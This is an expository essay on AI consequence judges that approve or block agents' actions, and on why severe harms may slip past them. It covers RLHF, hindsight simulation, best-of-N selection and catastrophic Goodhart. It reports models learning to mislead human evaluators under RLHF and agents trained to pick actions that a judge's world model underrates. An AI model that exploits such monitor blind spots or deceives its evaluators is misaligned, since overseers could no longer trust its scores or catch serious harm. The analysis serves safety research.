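# Why severe harms fall in the blind spots of language-model consequence judges

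## Language models as judges of an action's consequences

A consequence judge is a language model that predicts an action's consequences and scores how good or harmful they are. Developers can use the score as a reward when they train another AI system. They can also use it to check the actions of a finished agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and operating software. The agent proposes a step, and the judge approves or blocks it before the agent takes it. Several systems that check agents this way appeared in 2026. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SafePred, which predicts an action's risks and compares them with written safety policies, and SeerGuard, which does something similar for agents that operate phones.

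Language models that judge an action's consequences may err most where the harm is greatest. Severe harms tend to be rare, unprecedented, or the result of a long causal chain, and a model's training text may cover such cases poorly. This is still an open question, because some evidence suggests that the judges overreact to danger, and their training text contains much of the record of past disasters.

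### An agent deletes some old log files

An agent looking after a server with a nearly full disk might propose a command that deletes log files (programs' records of their own activity) that are more than ten days old. A judge has to decide whether the command may run.

The judge's world model is the part that simulates what happens next. It estimates $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of each possible next state of the world given the current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses a fuller version that also predicts rewards and safety costs. Applying the model repeatedly, each time to the state it has just produced, gives a rollout, which is one simulated course of events following the action. In one rollout, the command frees some space and nobody notices. In another, a security team looks for a three-week-old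 login record and finds it gone. Agents rarely come with a separate simulator. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) notes that recent ones prompt the language model itself to simulate the outcome.

In December 2021, a backup program on Kyoto University's supercomputer erased about 34 million user files, totaling about 77 terabytes, in less than two days. The loss affected 14 research groups, four of which could not restore their data from backup, according to Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021). The supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, explained the cause in a letter that The Stack translated. The program contained a command to delete log files older than ten days. Engineers renamed a variable in the script to make it easier to read, then overwrote the script while it was still running. The system loaded the new version partway through the run, which left the variable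 without a value, so the command deleted files in the users' storage instead of the log directory.

Severity is how large a harm would be if it happened, regardless of its probability. For Kyoto, the severity is the lost research, whether the odds of losing it were one in ten or one in a million. A miss is a harmful action that the judge scores as acceptable. The release of the new script would have been a miss if a judge had approved it, even though every line looked reasonable and a human reviewer would probably have approved it too. Zhao and colleagues point out that when most actions in a test are harmless, a judge can be highly accurate overall and still miss a substantial fraction of the dangerous ones.

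### Harmful words and harmful outcomes

Much safety work on language models concerns recognising text that looks dangerous, which is a different task from judging consequences. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes semantic risk, which is how alarming a request sounds, from outcome risk, which is how much harm would follow from fulfilling it. In the paper's example, models often refuse to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) because of the word "kill". The log-deletion command has low semantic risk but high outcome risk. It looks like routine maintenance, so a filter that looks for threatening language would miss it.

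Models seem better at judging a request's wording than its outcome. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tested models that take both images and text on requests whose danger lay in the pictured situation rather than in any stated bad intent. Gemini-3-Pro failed to notice the hazard at all in 29.7% of cases. A lack of instruction may explain some of these failures, since the much smaller Gemma-3-12B failed in only 2.9% of cases when the prompt included a safety policy for the relevant category. A consequence judge is explicitly told to look for consequences, so Gemini-3-Pro's result may understate how well such a judge can do.

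Judging an action in advance also differs from judging it afterwards. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) gives a language model the log of what an agent did and asks it to score, from 0 to 6, the severity of the worst outcome the agent actually caused. Even after a harm has occurred, the evidence can be incomplete. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (2026), Setia, Neekhra and Gupta found that a judge reading only the record of an agent's words and actions caught 53% of the confirmed harms in two test environments. Combining its verdicts with those of a judge that inspected the changed environment raised the figure to 94%. A consequence judge has to give its verdict before the environment changes, so it must simulate whatever it cannot read from the proposed action.

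### Feedback that comes before the outcome

Researchers proposed training on simulated consequences in response to a problem with the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from an assistant and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly on the reward model.

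People usually give this feedback right away, and *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that it therefore trains models to seek immediate approval. But the value of advice often depends on what happens after the conversation ends. Evaluators try to account for this, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as mentally extending unfinished behaviour towards its likely outcome. Their ratings therefore depend on a forecast, which the answer they are rating can influence. For example, an assistant can get a good rating by making a purchase sound wonderful, because the user rates the advice before receiving the product.

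Experiments support part of this. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared training on an imperfect reward with training on an oracle reward that tracked correctness. Models trained on the imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong, while the oracle reward led to a much smaller rise in wrong answers that people accepted. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that deception can emerge when evaluators see only part of what happens. Forecasting is a separate difficulty, because an evaluator who has read a whole conversation can still be wrong about the future.

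### Hindsight simulation

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose to take the forecasting away from the evaluator. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for feedback. One round runs as follows:

1. The assistant advises a user, for instance on which of three televisions to buy.
2. A simulated user reads the advice and acts, by buying one of the three or none.
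3. A world model produces the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the user required.
4. The evaluator, now aware of the outcome, gives feedback on the assistant.

The developers then fine-tune the assistant on this feedback as they would in ordinary RLHF.

The experiments covered three consultancy tasks: shopping in an online marketplace, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. The assistant could see a table of each option's features, but the user had to ask about them. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, both small by current standards. Llama-3.1-70B served as the evaluator and, in the main results, also as the world model, so the assistants were already being trained on the judgments of a consequence judge. For each task, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 preference pairs for training and 1,000 for validation, and kept a further 1,200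 examples for testing.

They scored true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an item that lacks the required feature. Buying an item that has the feature scores the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid, so a suitable $1,860 television scores 0.77 if the cheapest suitable one was $1,438. Satisfaction ratings are rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The table gives the marketplace results for Llama-2-7B. PPO is a training method that uses a separate reward model, while DPO learns directly from the preference pairs.

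| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight, 70B world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight, assistant's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight, 70B world model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers of the assistant trained on immediate feedback were very satisfied, but most bought the wrong product. In one dialogue, the user wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. This assistant recommended a $1,010 set, although its own table didn't list that set's resolution. The assistant trained with hindsight correctly recommended a $1,438 set. The hindsight-trained assistant's mean utility was 0.18, only slightly better than buying nothing, so its result is impressive mainly in comparison with immediate feedback.

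The result also held in a study with 200 people. At the end of the conversation, participants rated the two versions of Llama-3-8B nearly the same, with 3.74 out of 5 for the immediate-feedback version and 3.69 for the hindsight version. After they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the immediate-feedback version's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight version's was 3.71. The share of buyers who regretted their choice was 64% with the immediate-feedback version and 23% with the hindsight version. Participants judged real features of the items rather than simulated futures, so the study tests the assistants that the method produced but not the world model's accuracy.

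A rollout can leave out the fact that matters even when everything in it is accurate. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the options had them, one at $950 and the other at $770. The assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 machine. The customer bought it, and the racks adjusted as promised. Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to "partial hindsight", in which the evaluator does not observe the other items. Their "oracle" variant reveals the full set of information.

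### A worst case of −1

The worst possible outcome in these tasks is a bad purchase. That is reasonable for an experiment on shopping advice, but it means we can't learn from the results how the method handles severe harm. If the world model got one purchase in a thousand completely wrong, mean utility would change by at most 0.002, far less than the reported uncertainty of about 0.03. Likewise, the weaker world model's good results in the table show only that rough simulation is enough when every mistake is minor and the outcome, such as whether a television has 8K, is one step from the action.

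The theory in the paper makes a similar assumption. Liang and colleagues prove that a simulation of $N$ steps estimates the difference in utility between two policies to within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible reward at any step and $\gamma$, a number below 1, is the factor by which each further step counts for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, fifty steps bring the error below 0.1. If the range of rewards grows a thousandfold, the same precision takes 115 steps. That is not a dramatic increase, and on this count severe harm looks manageable. But the result only covers the error from stopping the simulation early. It takes for granted that the steps before the cut-off follow the true probabilities, and for a severe harm that is the very thing in doubt. Liang and colleagues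 themselves caution that a simple query may not capture intricate causal relationships over a long horizon, a gap that simulators built to find long-term risks try to fill.

### What the independence of errors covers

Liang and colleagues argue that a world model's mistakes should do little damage. In RLHF, the evaluator's beliefs about the world come partly from the conversation, so the assistant can benefit by distorting them. In hindsight simulation, a world model simulates the outcome, and the developers can leave the conversation out of its prompt. Its errors then don't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant has no incentive to distort its predictions.

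This argument seems right about persuasion, because talking up a television no longer changes the simulated television. But the assistant's words still affect what the user buys, and the purchase determines which outcome the world model has to predict. A world model might wrongly credit every television of a certain brand with 8K resolution. The assistant cannot create or enlarge that error, but it will earn a better score whenever it steers a user who wants 8K towards that brand. Even if the errors are independent of the conversation, they can all be too optimistic about the same kind of action.

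This protection is weaker when the AI system acts for itself. The developers can hide an agent's commentary from the judge, but not the proposed command, because the world model has to simulate it. And if the score serves as a training reward, the agent gets better at whatever the world model predicts will go well. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), which trains research agents in this way, states that training then increases the predicted score rather than the real one, and that the two can differ. Wang and colleagues add that optimisation can favour the actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. This selection effect makes a judge's average error a poor guide to the harm it lets through. For the agent on the server, a world model that never simulates a script changing halfway through its run will give the Kyoto update a good score, with or without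 the agent's explanation.

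## What it means for a judge's error to grow with the harm

The claim that a consequence judge errs most where harm is greatest can mean several things, and not all of them are worrying. Let $H$ be the harm an action will really cause and $J$ the harm the judge predicts, so that a high $J$ counts against the action. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- The error-size claim is that the gap $H-J$ tends to grow as $H$ grows.
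- The miss-rate claim is that the judge is more likely to approve a harmful action when the harm is severe.
- The underestimation claim is that actions with a low predicted harm turn out, on average, to be more harmful than predicted.

The claim that a judge's error grows with the harm is true of almost any judge, even one that uses its information perfectly, so it proves very little. The argument about blind spots depends on the other two claims.

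### Why even an ideal judge errs more on worse cases

Let $X$ be everything a judge can take into account before an action, such as the text of the command and the state of the server. An ideal judge would predict $J = \mathbb{E}[H \mid X]$, the average harm of all actions with the same $X$. This judge is perfectly calibrated, so the actions for which it predicts a harm of 5 have an average harm of 5.

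The ideal judge's error averages zero for every value of $X$, because any leftover pattern would be information it had failed to use. Its prediction depends only on $X$, so the error is uncorrelated with the prediction. But the true harm is the prediction plus the error, and therefore

$$\operatorname{Cov}(H-J,\,H)=\operatorname{Cov}(H-J,\,J)+\operatorname{Var}(H-J)=\operatorname{Var}(H-J).$$

The right-hand side is positive if the judge is ever wrong, so the ideal judge's errors rise with the harm. Dividing by $\operatorname{Var}(H)$ gives the slope of a straight line fitted to the errors against the harm. If the visible information accounts for 30% of the variance in harm, the line rises by 0.7 for each extra unit of harm.

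Suppose a thousand maintenance scripts look exactly alike, but one will cause 1,000 units of harm and the rest will cause none. The ideal judge predicts 1 unit of harm for each script. That prediction is 1 unit too high for 999 of the scripts and 999 units too low for the harmful one, although the predicted total of 1,000 units is exactly right.

The identity describes an overall trend, which need not hold at every level of harm. Some of the worst actions, such as a command to delete an entire customer database, are easy to recognise. A judge could predict the harm from those perfectly and make all its mistakes on subtler, mid-sized harms.

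The same problem arises in evaluating weather and economic forecasts. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that when outcomes are noisy, even the most skilful forecasts look bad if they are judged only on cases with extreme outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, after which everyone asks whether the forecast predicted it. If forecasts are checked only on such days, a calibrated forecast will look too low. This also rewards exaggeration, because false alarms are never counted.

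A collection of disasters that a judge had scored as low-risk is therefore weak evidence of a blind spot. A low score for the Kyoto script might even have been correct, if scripts that look like it almost never do damage. A fairer test takes all the actions with a predicted harm of about 1, including those that caused no harm, and checks whether their actual harm averages about 1. *Forecaster's Dilemma* confirms that grouping cases by forecast avoids the bias that comes from grouping them by outcome.

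### How a few misses can carry most of the harm

If a judge predicts expected harm, an action is harder to approve when its possible harm is more severe. Suppose the judge approves any action with a predicted harm below 0.5. It then approves an action that might cause a harm of 10 only if it puts the probability below 5%, and one that might cause a harm of 1,000 only if it puts the probability below 0.05%. Misses therefore become more common as severity rises only if the visible warning signs fade faster than the severity grows, or if the judge gives severe outcomes less probability than the signs justify.

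This protection depends on the judge multiplying probability by severity. A judge that only answers "safe" or "unsafe" may not do so. A short scale, such as 0 to 6, also helps little if a developer treats the points as amounts of harm, because the loss of one file and the loss of a data centre would be only a few points apart.

An invented example shows what is at stake if severe harms do slip through more often. A judge faces 991 harmful actions, most of them minor:

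| Harm per action | Harmful actions | Miss rate | Expected misses | Expected missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 5% | 45 | 45 |
| 10 | 90 | 10% | 9 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 80% | 0.8 | 800 |
| All | 991 | 5.5% | 54.8 | 935 |

The judge misses about 5.5% of the harmful actions, but those actions account for 935 of the total harm of 2,800, or 33%. This share of total harm that the judge lets through is the harm-weighted miss rate. It is about six times what it would be if the judge missed 5.5% of harmful actions at every level of severity.

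The relation between the two rates is simple. If $h$ is the severity of a harmful action and $m$ the probability that the judge misses it, then

$$\text{harm-weighted miss rate}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[hm]}{\mathbb{E}[h]}=\mathbb{E}[m]+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(h,m)}{\mathbb{E}[h]}.$$

The harm-weighted miss rate exceeds the ordinary one exactly when misses and severity are positively correlated. If the judge is better at spotting severe harms than minor ones, the covariance is negative and the ordinary miss rate overstates how much harm the judge misses. Cutting the miss rate for the most severe action from 80% to 1%, with everything else unchanged, would lower the harm-weighted rate to 5.2%.

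The harm-weighted rate in the example is therefore hard to estimate, because it depends almost entirely on whether the judge catches the worst action. In a single run, the judge lets through on average about 5% of the harm if it catches that action and about 41% if it doesn't. A test set with the same mix as the table would contain only one severe case, so a developer would learn very little from it. To show with 95% confidence that the judge misses fewer than 1% of severe cases, the developer would have to test it on about 300 of them and find no misses.

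Harm in the example is roughly heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values make up much of the total. The worst action alone accounts for 36% of the harm. If every action had caused a similar amount of harm, the two miss rates would have been nearly equal, no matter which actions the judge missed.

### When approved actions are worse than their scores

A judge can miss severe harms more often than minor ones without underestimating harm overall. Suppose the judge in the table approves 10,000 actions, nearly all of them harmless, and predicts a harm of 0.0935 for each. Those actions cause an expected harm of 935, equal to the total it predicted. Its predictions are accurate on average, even though its misses still fall mostly on the worst case. A developer who knows that each approval causes an average harm of 0.0935 can decide whether the agent's work is worth that much harm.

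A judge that halves every estimate underestimates minor and severe harms by the same proportion. A developer who discovered this could correct it by doubling the scores. A judge that is accurate about minor harms but gives no weight to severe ones is much harder to correct, because no single factor works for both.

With heavy-tailed harm, a calibrated judge can easily look too pessimistic. A log of 1,000 approved actions from the example would contain the missed catastrophe about 8% of the time. The other logs would show an average harm of about 0.0135, a seventh of what the judge predicted. A developer who adjusted the judge to fit one of these other logs would make it underestimate harm, even though the data would seem to support the change.

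### Selection finds the misses

So far the judge has only checked actions an agent would have proposed anyway. In training, its scores also affect which actions the agent proposes. Suppose an agent can free disk space with any of a thousand commands. Nine hundred are slow and each reliably causes a harm of 2. The remaining hundred look alike, but 99 are harmless and one causes a harm of 1,000, so their average harm is 10. An untrained agent that picks at random causes an average harm of 2.8.

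A calibrated judge predicts a harm of 2 for the slow commands and 10 for the others. An agent trained on its scores learns to use the slow commands, and they cause a harm of 2, as predicted. More generally, if $J=\mathbb{E}[H\mid X]$ and the agent's choice depends only on information in $X$, the expected harm of the chosen action equals the judge's prediction for it, including when the agent picks the action with the lowest predicted harm. This is true even though the size of this judge's error grows with the harm.

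Now suppose the judge's world model never simulates the one catastrophic command. The judge predicts a harm of 2 for the slow commands and 0 for the other hundred, including the catastrophic one. It is wrong about only one command in a thousand, and before training it underestimates the harm by 1 per action on average. The trained agent always picks from the hundred, so the judge predicts no harm, but the average harm rises to 10, which is worse than if the agent chose at random. The agent did not have to influence the simulation for this to happen, as with the television brand wrongly credited with 8K resolution.

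Calibration over the untrained agent's actions isn't enough to prevent this. A judge that predicted 2.8 for all thousand commands would be perfectly calibrated for an agent that picks at random. If the agent later came to prefer the fast commands for their speed, the average harm would rise to 10 while the prediction stayed at 2.8. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a similar case, in which a reward looks predictive during training but optimising it lowers the rate of acceptable outputs. *CriticHack* (2026), a paper on training robots, cites a more general result by Fluri and others that a reward model with a low prediction error can still lead to a policy far from the best available.

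The simplest form of selection is best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates $N$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express its expected result as

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du,$$

where $u$ is a candidate's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of candidates at that rank. As $N$ grows, the factor $Nu^{N-1}$ puts more and more weight on the top ranks. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. Most tests of reward models measure average performance over all ranks, which includes many candidates that selection would never pick.

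More sampling makes the result worse only if $Q$ decreases near the top. Gui and colleagues also show that a fault confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of ranks changes the expected result by at most $N\delta$ times the range of possible outcomes. A fault in one candidate in 10,000 is therefore negligible for shopping advice, but if the worst outcome is a harm of 100,000, the fault could add an average harm of 10 per choice even without selection ($N = 1$).

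Selection can go wrong even if the judge is unbiased at every level of harm. Gui and colleagues consider a score equal to the true quality plus normally distributed noise, where the amount of noise depends on the quality. As $N$ grows, the quality of the selected candidate approaches whatever level has the most noise. A very high score requires very good quality or very large noise, and beyond a certain point large noise is the more likely explanation. If a judge's predictions are noisiest for the most harmful actions, strong enough selection will pick the most harmful actions.

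Simulations tested this, with true quality ranging from about −1.73 to 1.73 and random selection scoring 0. When the noise was greatest for the worst candidates, results in four of the settings improved at first and then fell as $N$ rose to 512, in one case to below random selection. In one of the failing settings, the scores still ranked candidates with 0.83 accuracy, so a standard accuracy test would probably have missed the failure.

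How soon the decline starts depends on the details. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, with means $\mu_c > \mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c < \sigma_w$, the incorrect answers catch up at roughly

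$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

candidates. With safe actions in place of correct answers, suppose they score 3 points higher on average and the harmful actions' standard deviation is larger by 1. The harmful actions then catch up at about 90 candidates. If the standard deviation is larger by only half a point, it takes about 66 million. The formula ignores the proportion of harmful actions, and if they are rare they catch up later. Still, it shows why a test that compares answers in pairs can mislead. Pairwise accuracy determines whether two candidates are better than one, but the outcome with very many candidates depends on the extreme scores.

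Real reward models failed less often than these examples might suggest. Gui and colleagues analysed public data with 32 answers per question on five kinds of task, including mathematics, science and programming. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare, and all occurred in programming. They also had four reward models score 256 answers per problem on two sets of mathematics questions. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, none of the accuracy curves showed a statistically supported decline as the number of candidates grew. The one clear failure came when a reward model received only the answers. Its accuracy on the harder set then peaked at 4 candidates instead of 64, and had fallen by 6 percentage points by 256 candidates.

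This is reassuring about ordinary reward models, but it doesn't settle whether the same holds for consequence judges. The answers were either right or wrong, so no mistake could be a thousand times worse than another. Gui and colleagues also warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of candidates tested.

### The theorem on heavy-tailed reward error

Developers know that reward models make mistakes, so they usually limit how far training can take a model from its starting point. The standard limit is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained model's output probabilities differ from the original model's. Developers assume that the reward model is most reliable on outputs the original model would plausibly have produced. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely. The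 title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it.

They write the measured reward as $U=V+\varepsilon$, where $V$ is the true utility and $\varepsilon$ the reward model's error. The result depends on whether very large values of the reward are merely rare or vanishingly rare. In formal terms, a quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so that

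$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\Pr(U>x)=\infty\quad\text{for all } t>0.$$

If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. The policy behaves almost exactly like the original model, but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward.

Suppose the original model produces a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. If training raises this to once in a thousand, the average reward rises by more than 1, and the KL divergence from the original model is about 0.013. If training instead makes rewards above a million occur once in a million outputs, the average reward rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00003. The same gain thus requires much less divergence when it comes from rarer, more extreme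 outputs. If the rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, making rewards above 1,000 occur once in a thousand outputs would require a KL divergence of about 500.

When the heavy tail comes from the errors and not from the utility, the measured reward can grow without limit while the true utility stays no higher than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that policies with this outcome exist, but not that training will find them. They think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, and the true utility might then grow as well. They consider failure more likely if developers hold the divergence to a fixed limit.

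If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true utility, optimising the measured reward can raise the true utility without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and the proof that heavy-tailed rewards can defeat the KL penalty does not require it or any other assumption about how error and utility are related. Kwa and colleagues write that independence "seems to be violated in practice". In earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, optimising a reward model eventually lowered the true utility, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that a dependence between error and utility explains why this could happen without heavy tails.

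Weaker assumptions are not enough. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes errors only on middling outputs, those with a utility between −1 and 1, where its errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. An extremely high reward then almost always comes from a large error on a middling output. Kwa and colleagues give the resulting utility as 0 in the limit. It should be 1, because the better middling outputs need a slightly smaller error to reach the same reward. Either way, utility stops rising however strong the optimisation is.

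### Independent errors and calibrated errors

By the covariance identity above, a calibrated judge's errors must rise with the harm unless it makes no errors. A judge whose errors are independent of the harm adds noise to the truth, so its extreme predictions are too extreme and it is not calibrated. The independence assumed in the theorem on light-tailed errors is therefore different from calibration. It also differs from the independence that Liang and colleagues claim for hindsight simulation, where the simulated outcome does not depend on what the assistant said.

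Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens without independence. For a normally distributed goal with variance $a$ and error with variance $b$, let $c$ be their covariance. When the measured score exceeds a high threshold $m$, the expected value of the goal is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

With $a=2$, $b=1$ and independent errors, the goal reaches two thirds of the value the score predicts. For a consequence judge, the goal is low harm, and the covariance identity gives $c=-b$ if the judge is calibrated. The fraction is then exactly 1, so the chosen action is as good as its score. The same identity makes the error-size claim true.

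The errors become dangerous when they make bad actions look too much safer than they are. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra point of predicted safety makes the actions a quarter of a point worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi don't study this case, because they assume that the goal varies more than the error. Under that assumption, normally distributed errors never cause actions with higher predicted safety to be worse on average.

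They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors occur when the goal is lowest. Optimising the score then drives the goal to its minimum, which is worse than the return to the original level that Kwa and colleagues derive for independent errors. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the tail alone doesn't determine how much damage optimisation does. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that optimisation remains useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, but can become useless or harmful as the error's tail gets heavier in comparison.

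### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random sequences of text fragments with both models, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts that a Llama chat model had written. The rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except that Starling's results on random sequences were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for inputs with unusually high rewards. The best one scored only about 2 points above average, and using it in 1% of outputs would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 while producing a KL divergence of 13.35.

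Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But when they trained a small model to attack a newer reward model with strings of meaningless text, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail under the usual KL penalty. The attacked model's reward kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Rewards that look light-tailed on ordinary text may therefore not stay that way once a model is trained to get high scores.

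In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the tails of the reward distribution heavier by raising the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. This changes the spacing of the scores but not their order. During training with a KL penalty, the true quality, as estimated by a stronger reward model, then rose and collapsed. The change would not have affected best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order. So when a consequence judge is used in training, the sizes of its scores matter as well as how it ranks actions.

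If a judge scores only harm, its scores can't rise above zero, the score for a prediction of no harm. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, because the measured reward can't grow without limit. But the judge can still miss harms. If an action will cause a harm of a million and the judge predicts none, the true utility is minus a million, the error is plus a million, and the score is zero. The utility and the error can therefore both be heavy-tailed while the scores are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues mention this possibility but call it unusual. For a harm judge, every missed catastrophe has this form, so light-tailed scores are not evidence that the judge catches catastrophes.

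A lower limit on the score creates a different problem. Kwa and colleagues describe a share-trading agent whose developers clip its reward to a fixed range. The agent then has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Similarly, a harm judge with a worst possible score would not distinguish between catastrophes bad enough to receive it. If the judge also credits an action's benefits, such as profit or scientific progress, the upper limit may disappear and the original theorem can apply again.

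Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, studied bounded rewards. They estimated the tails for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses each, and found that they ranged from light to heavy. They use "heavy" in a different sense, to mean that many responses score close to the maximum. That is probably normal for a harm judge, since most actions an agent proposes are nearly harmless. Their analysis favours cautious selection then, because the differences between top scores are small and the errors can easily outweigh them.

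In their experiments, the true quality of the highest-scoring response eventually fell as the number of candidates rose towards 1,024. Gui and colleagues found a less worrying result, perhaps because their public data stopped at 32 candidates per question. Both groups worked with models that rate the quality of answers. To find the tail of a consequence judge's errors, researchers would have to compare its predictions with the harm that actions actually caused, including actions it had scored as harmless.

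## Whether severe harms are more often rare, novel or indirect

A judge will miss mainly severe harms only if something makes them harder to foresee than minor ones. The usual explanation is that severe harms are more often rare, novel or indirect. This is a claim about the world, so researchers can test it with accident investigations, disaster statistics and newspaper archives, without using a judge.

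### Three properties that come separately

A harm is rare if it seldom happens, novel if the record contains no precedent for it, and indirect if it follows only after several causal steps. A harm can have any one of these properties without the other two.

Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025). That makes it a rare cause of death there, but it has a long history and usually kills directly. A side effect of a new drug is novel when the first patient suffers it, but may soon be common if many people take the drug. Levees can cause an indirect harm that is neither rare nor novel. Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues (2022) point out in *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* that a levee can encourage people to settle on the floodplain behind it, which puts more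 homes in the way of the next flood that rises over the levee.

The loss of files at Kyoto University was rare, and it was indirect because several steps led from a renamed variable to the deleted files. But it was hardly novel, because programmers have long known that a delete command with an empty variable can erase the wrong files.

### Prevention removes the familiar disasters

The main argument for expecting severe harms to be unfamiliar is about prevention:

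1. People put barriers in the way of hazards they recognise.
2. They do this more thoroughly when the possible harm is severe.
3. They build no barriers against hazards they don't recognise.
4. The severe disasters that still happen therefore come disproportionately from unrecognised hazards.

Suppose there are 100 severe hazards, and each would cause one disaster if nothing stopped it. People recognise 90 of them and prevent 99% of the disasters those would cause, which leaves 0.9. The other ten go unrecognised and cause ten disasters. About 92% of the 10.9 remaining disasters therefore come from unrecognised hazards, even though people recognised 90% of the hazards.

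More generally, if $u$ is the share of hazards that people fail to recognise and $b$ is the share of recognised hazards that they block, the unfamiliar share of the remaining disasters is

$$\frac{u}{u+(1-u)(1-b)}.$$

The answer depends heavily on how good the barriers are:

| Unrecognised hazards, out of 100 | Recognised hazards blocked | Unfamiliar share of disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 92% |
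| 10 | 90% | 53% |
| 10 | 50% | 18% |
| 1 | 99% | 50% |

The argument needs the second premise because if people blocked the severe and minor hazards they recognise equally well, severe harms would be no more unfamiliar than minor ones. People tolerate many minor hazards because blocking them would be a greater burden than the harm. If they block only half of the minor hazards they recognise, 18% of minor mishaps are unfamiliar, compared with 92% of severe disasters.

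The third premise is too strong, because backups, fire doors and evacuation plans also protect people from hazards that nobody listed in advance. If such general precautions stopped half of the unrecognised hazards in the example, the unfamiliar share would fall to 85%. Frequency may require a bigger correction, because people tend to notice hazards that strike often. If each unrecognised hazard were only a tenth as likely to cause a disaster as a recognised one without barriers, that correction alone would lower the share to 53%.

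The share of harm that a judge misses depends on what other barriers have already stopped, so the 92% can't be read as that share. Suppose all the disasters are equally bad, and a judge catches every recognised hazard and misses every unrecognised one. If the judge is the only barrier, all 100 hazards reach it and it misses the ten unrecognised ones, so its harm-weighted miss rate is 10%. If other barriers have already stopped 99% of the recognised hazards, the judge misses ten of the remaining 10.9, and its rate is 92%. The judge misses the same ten hazards in both cases, so a high rate can mean that the other barriers work well and leave it mostly difficult cases.

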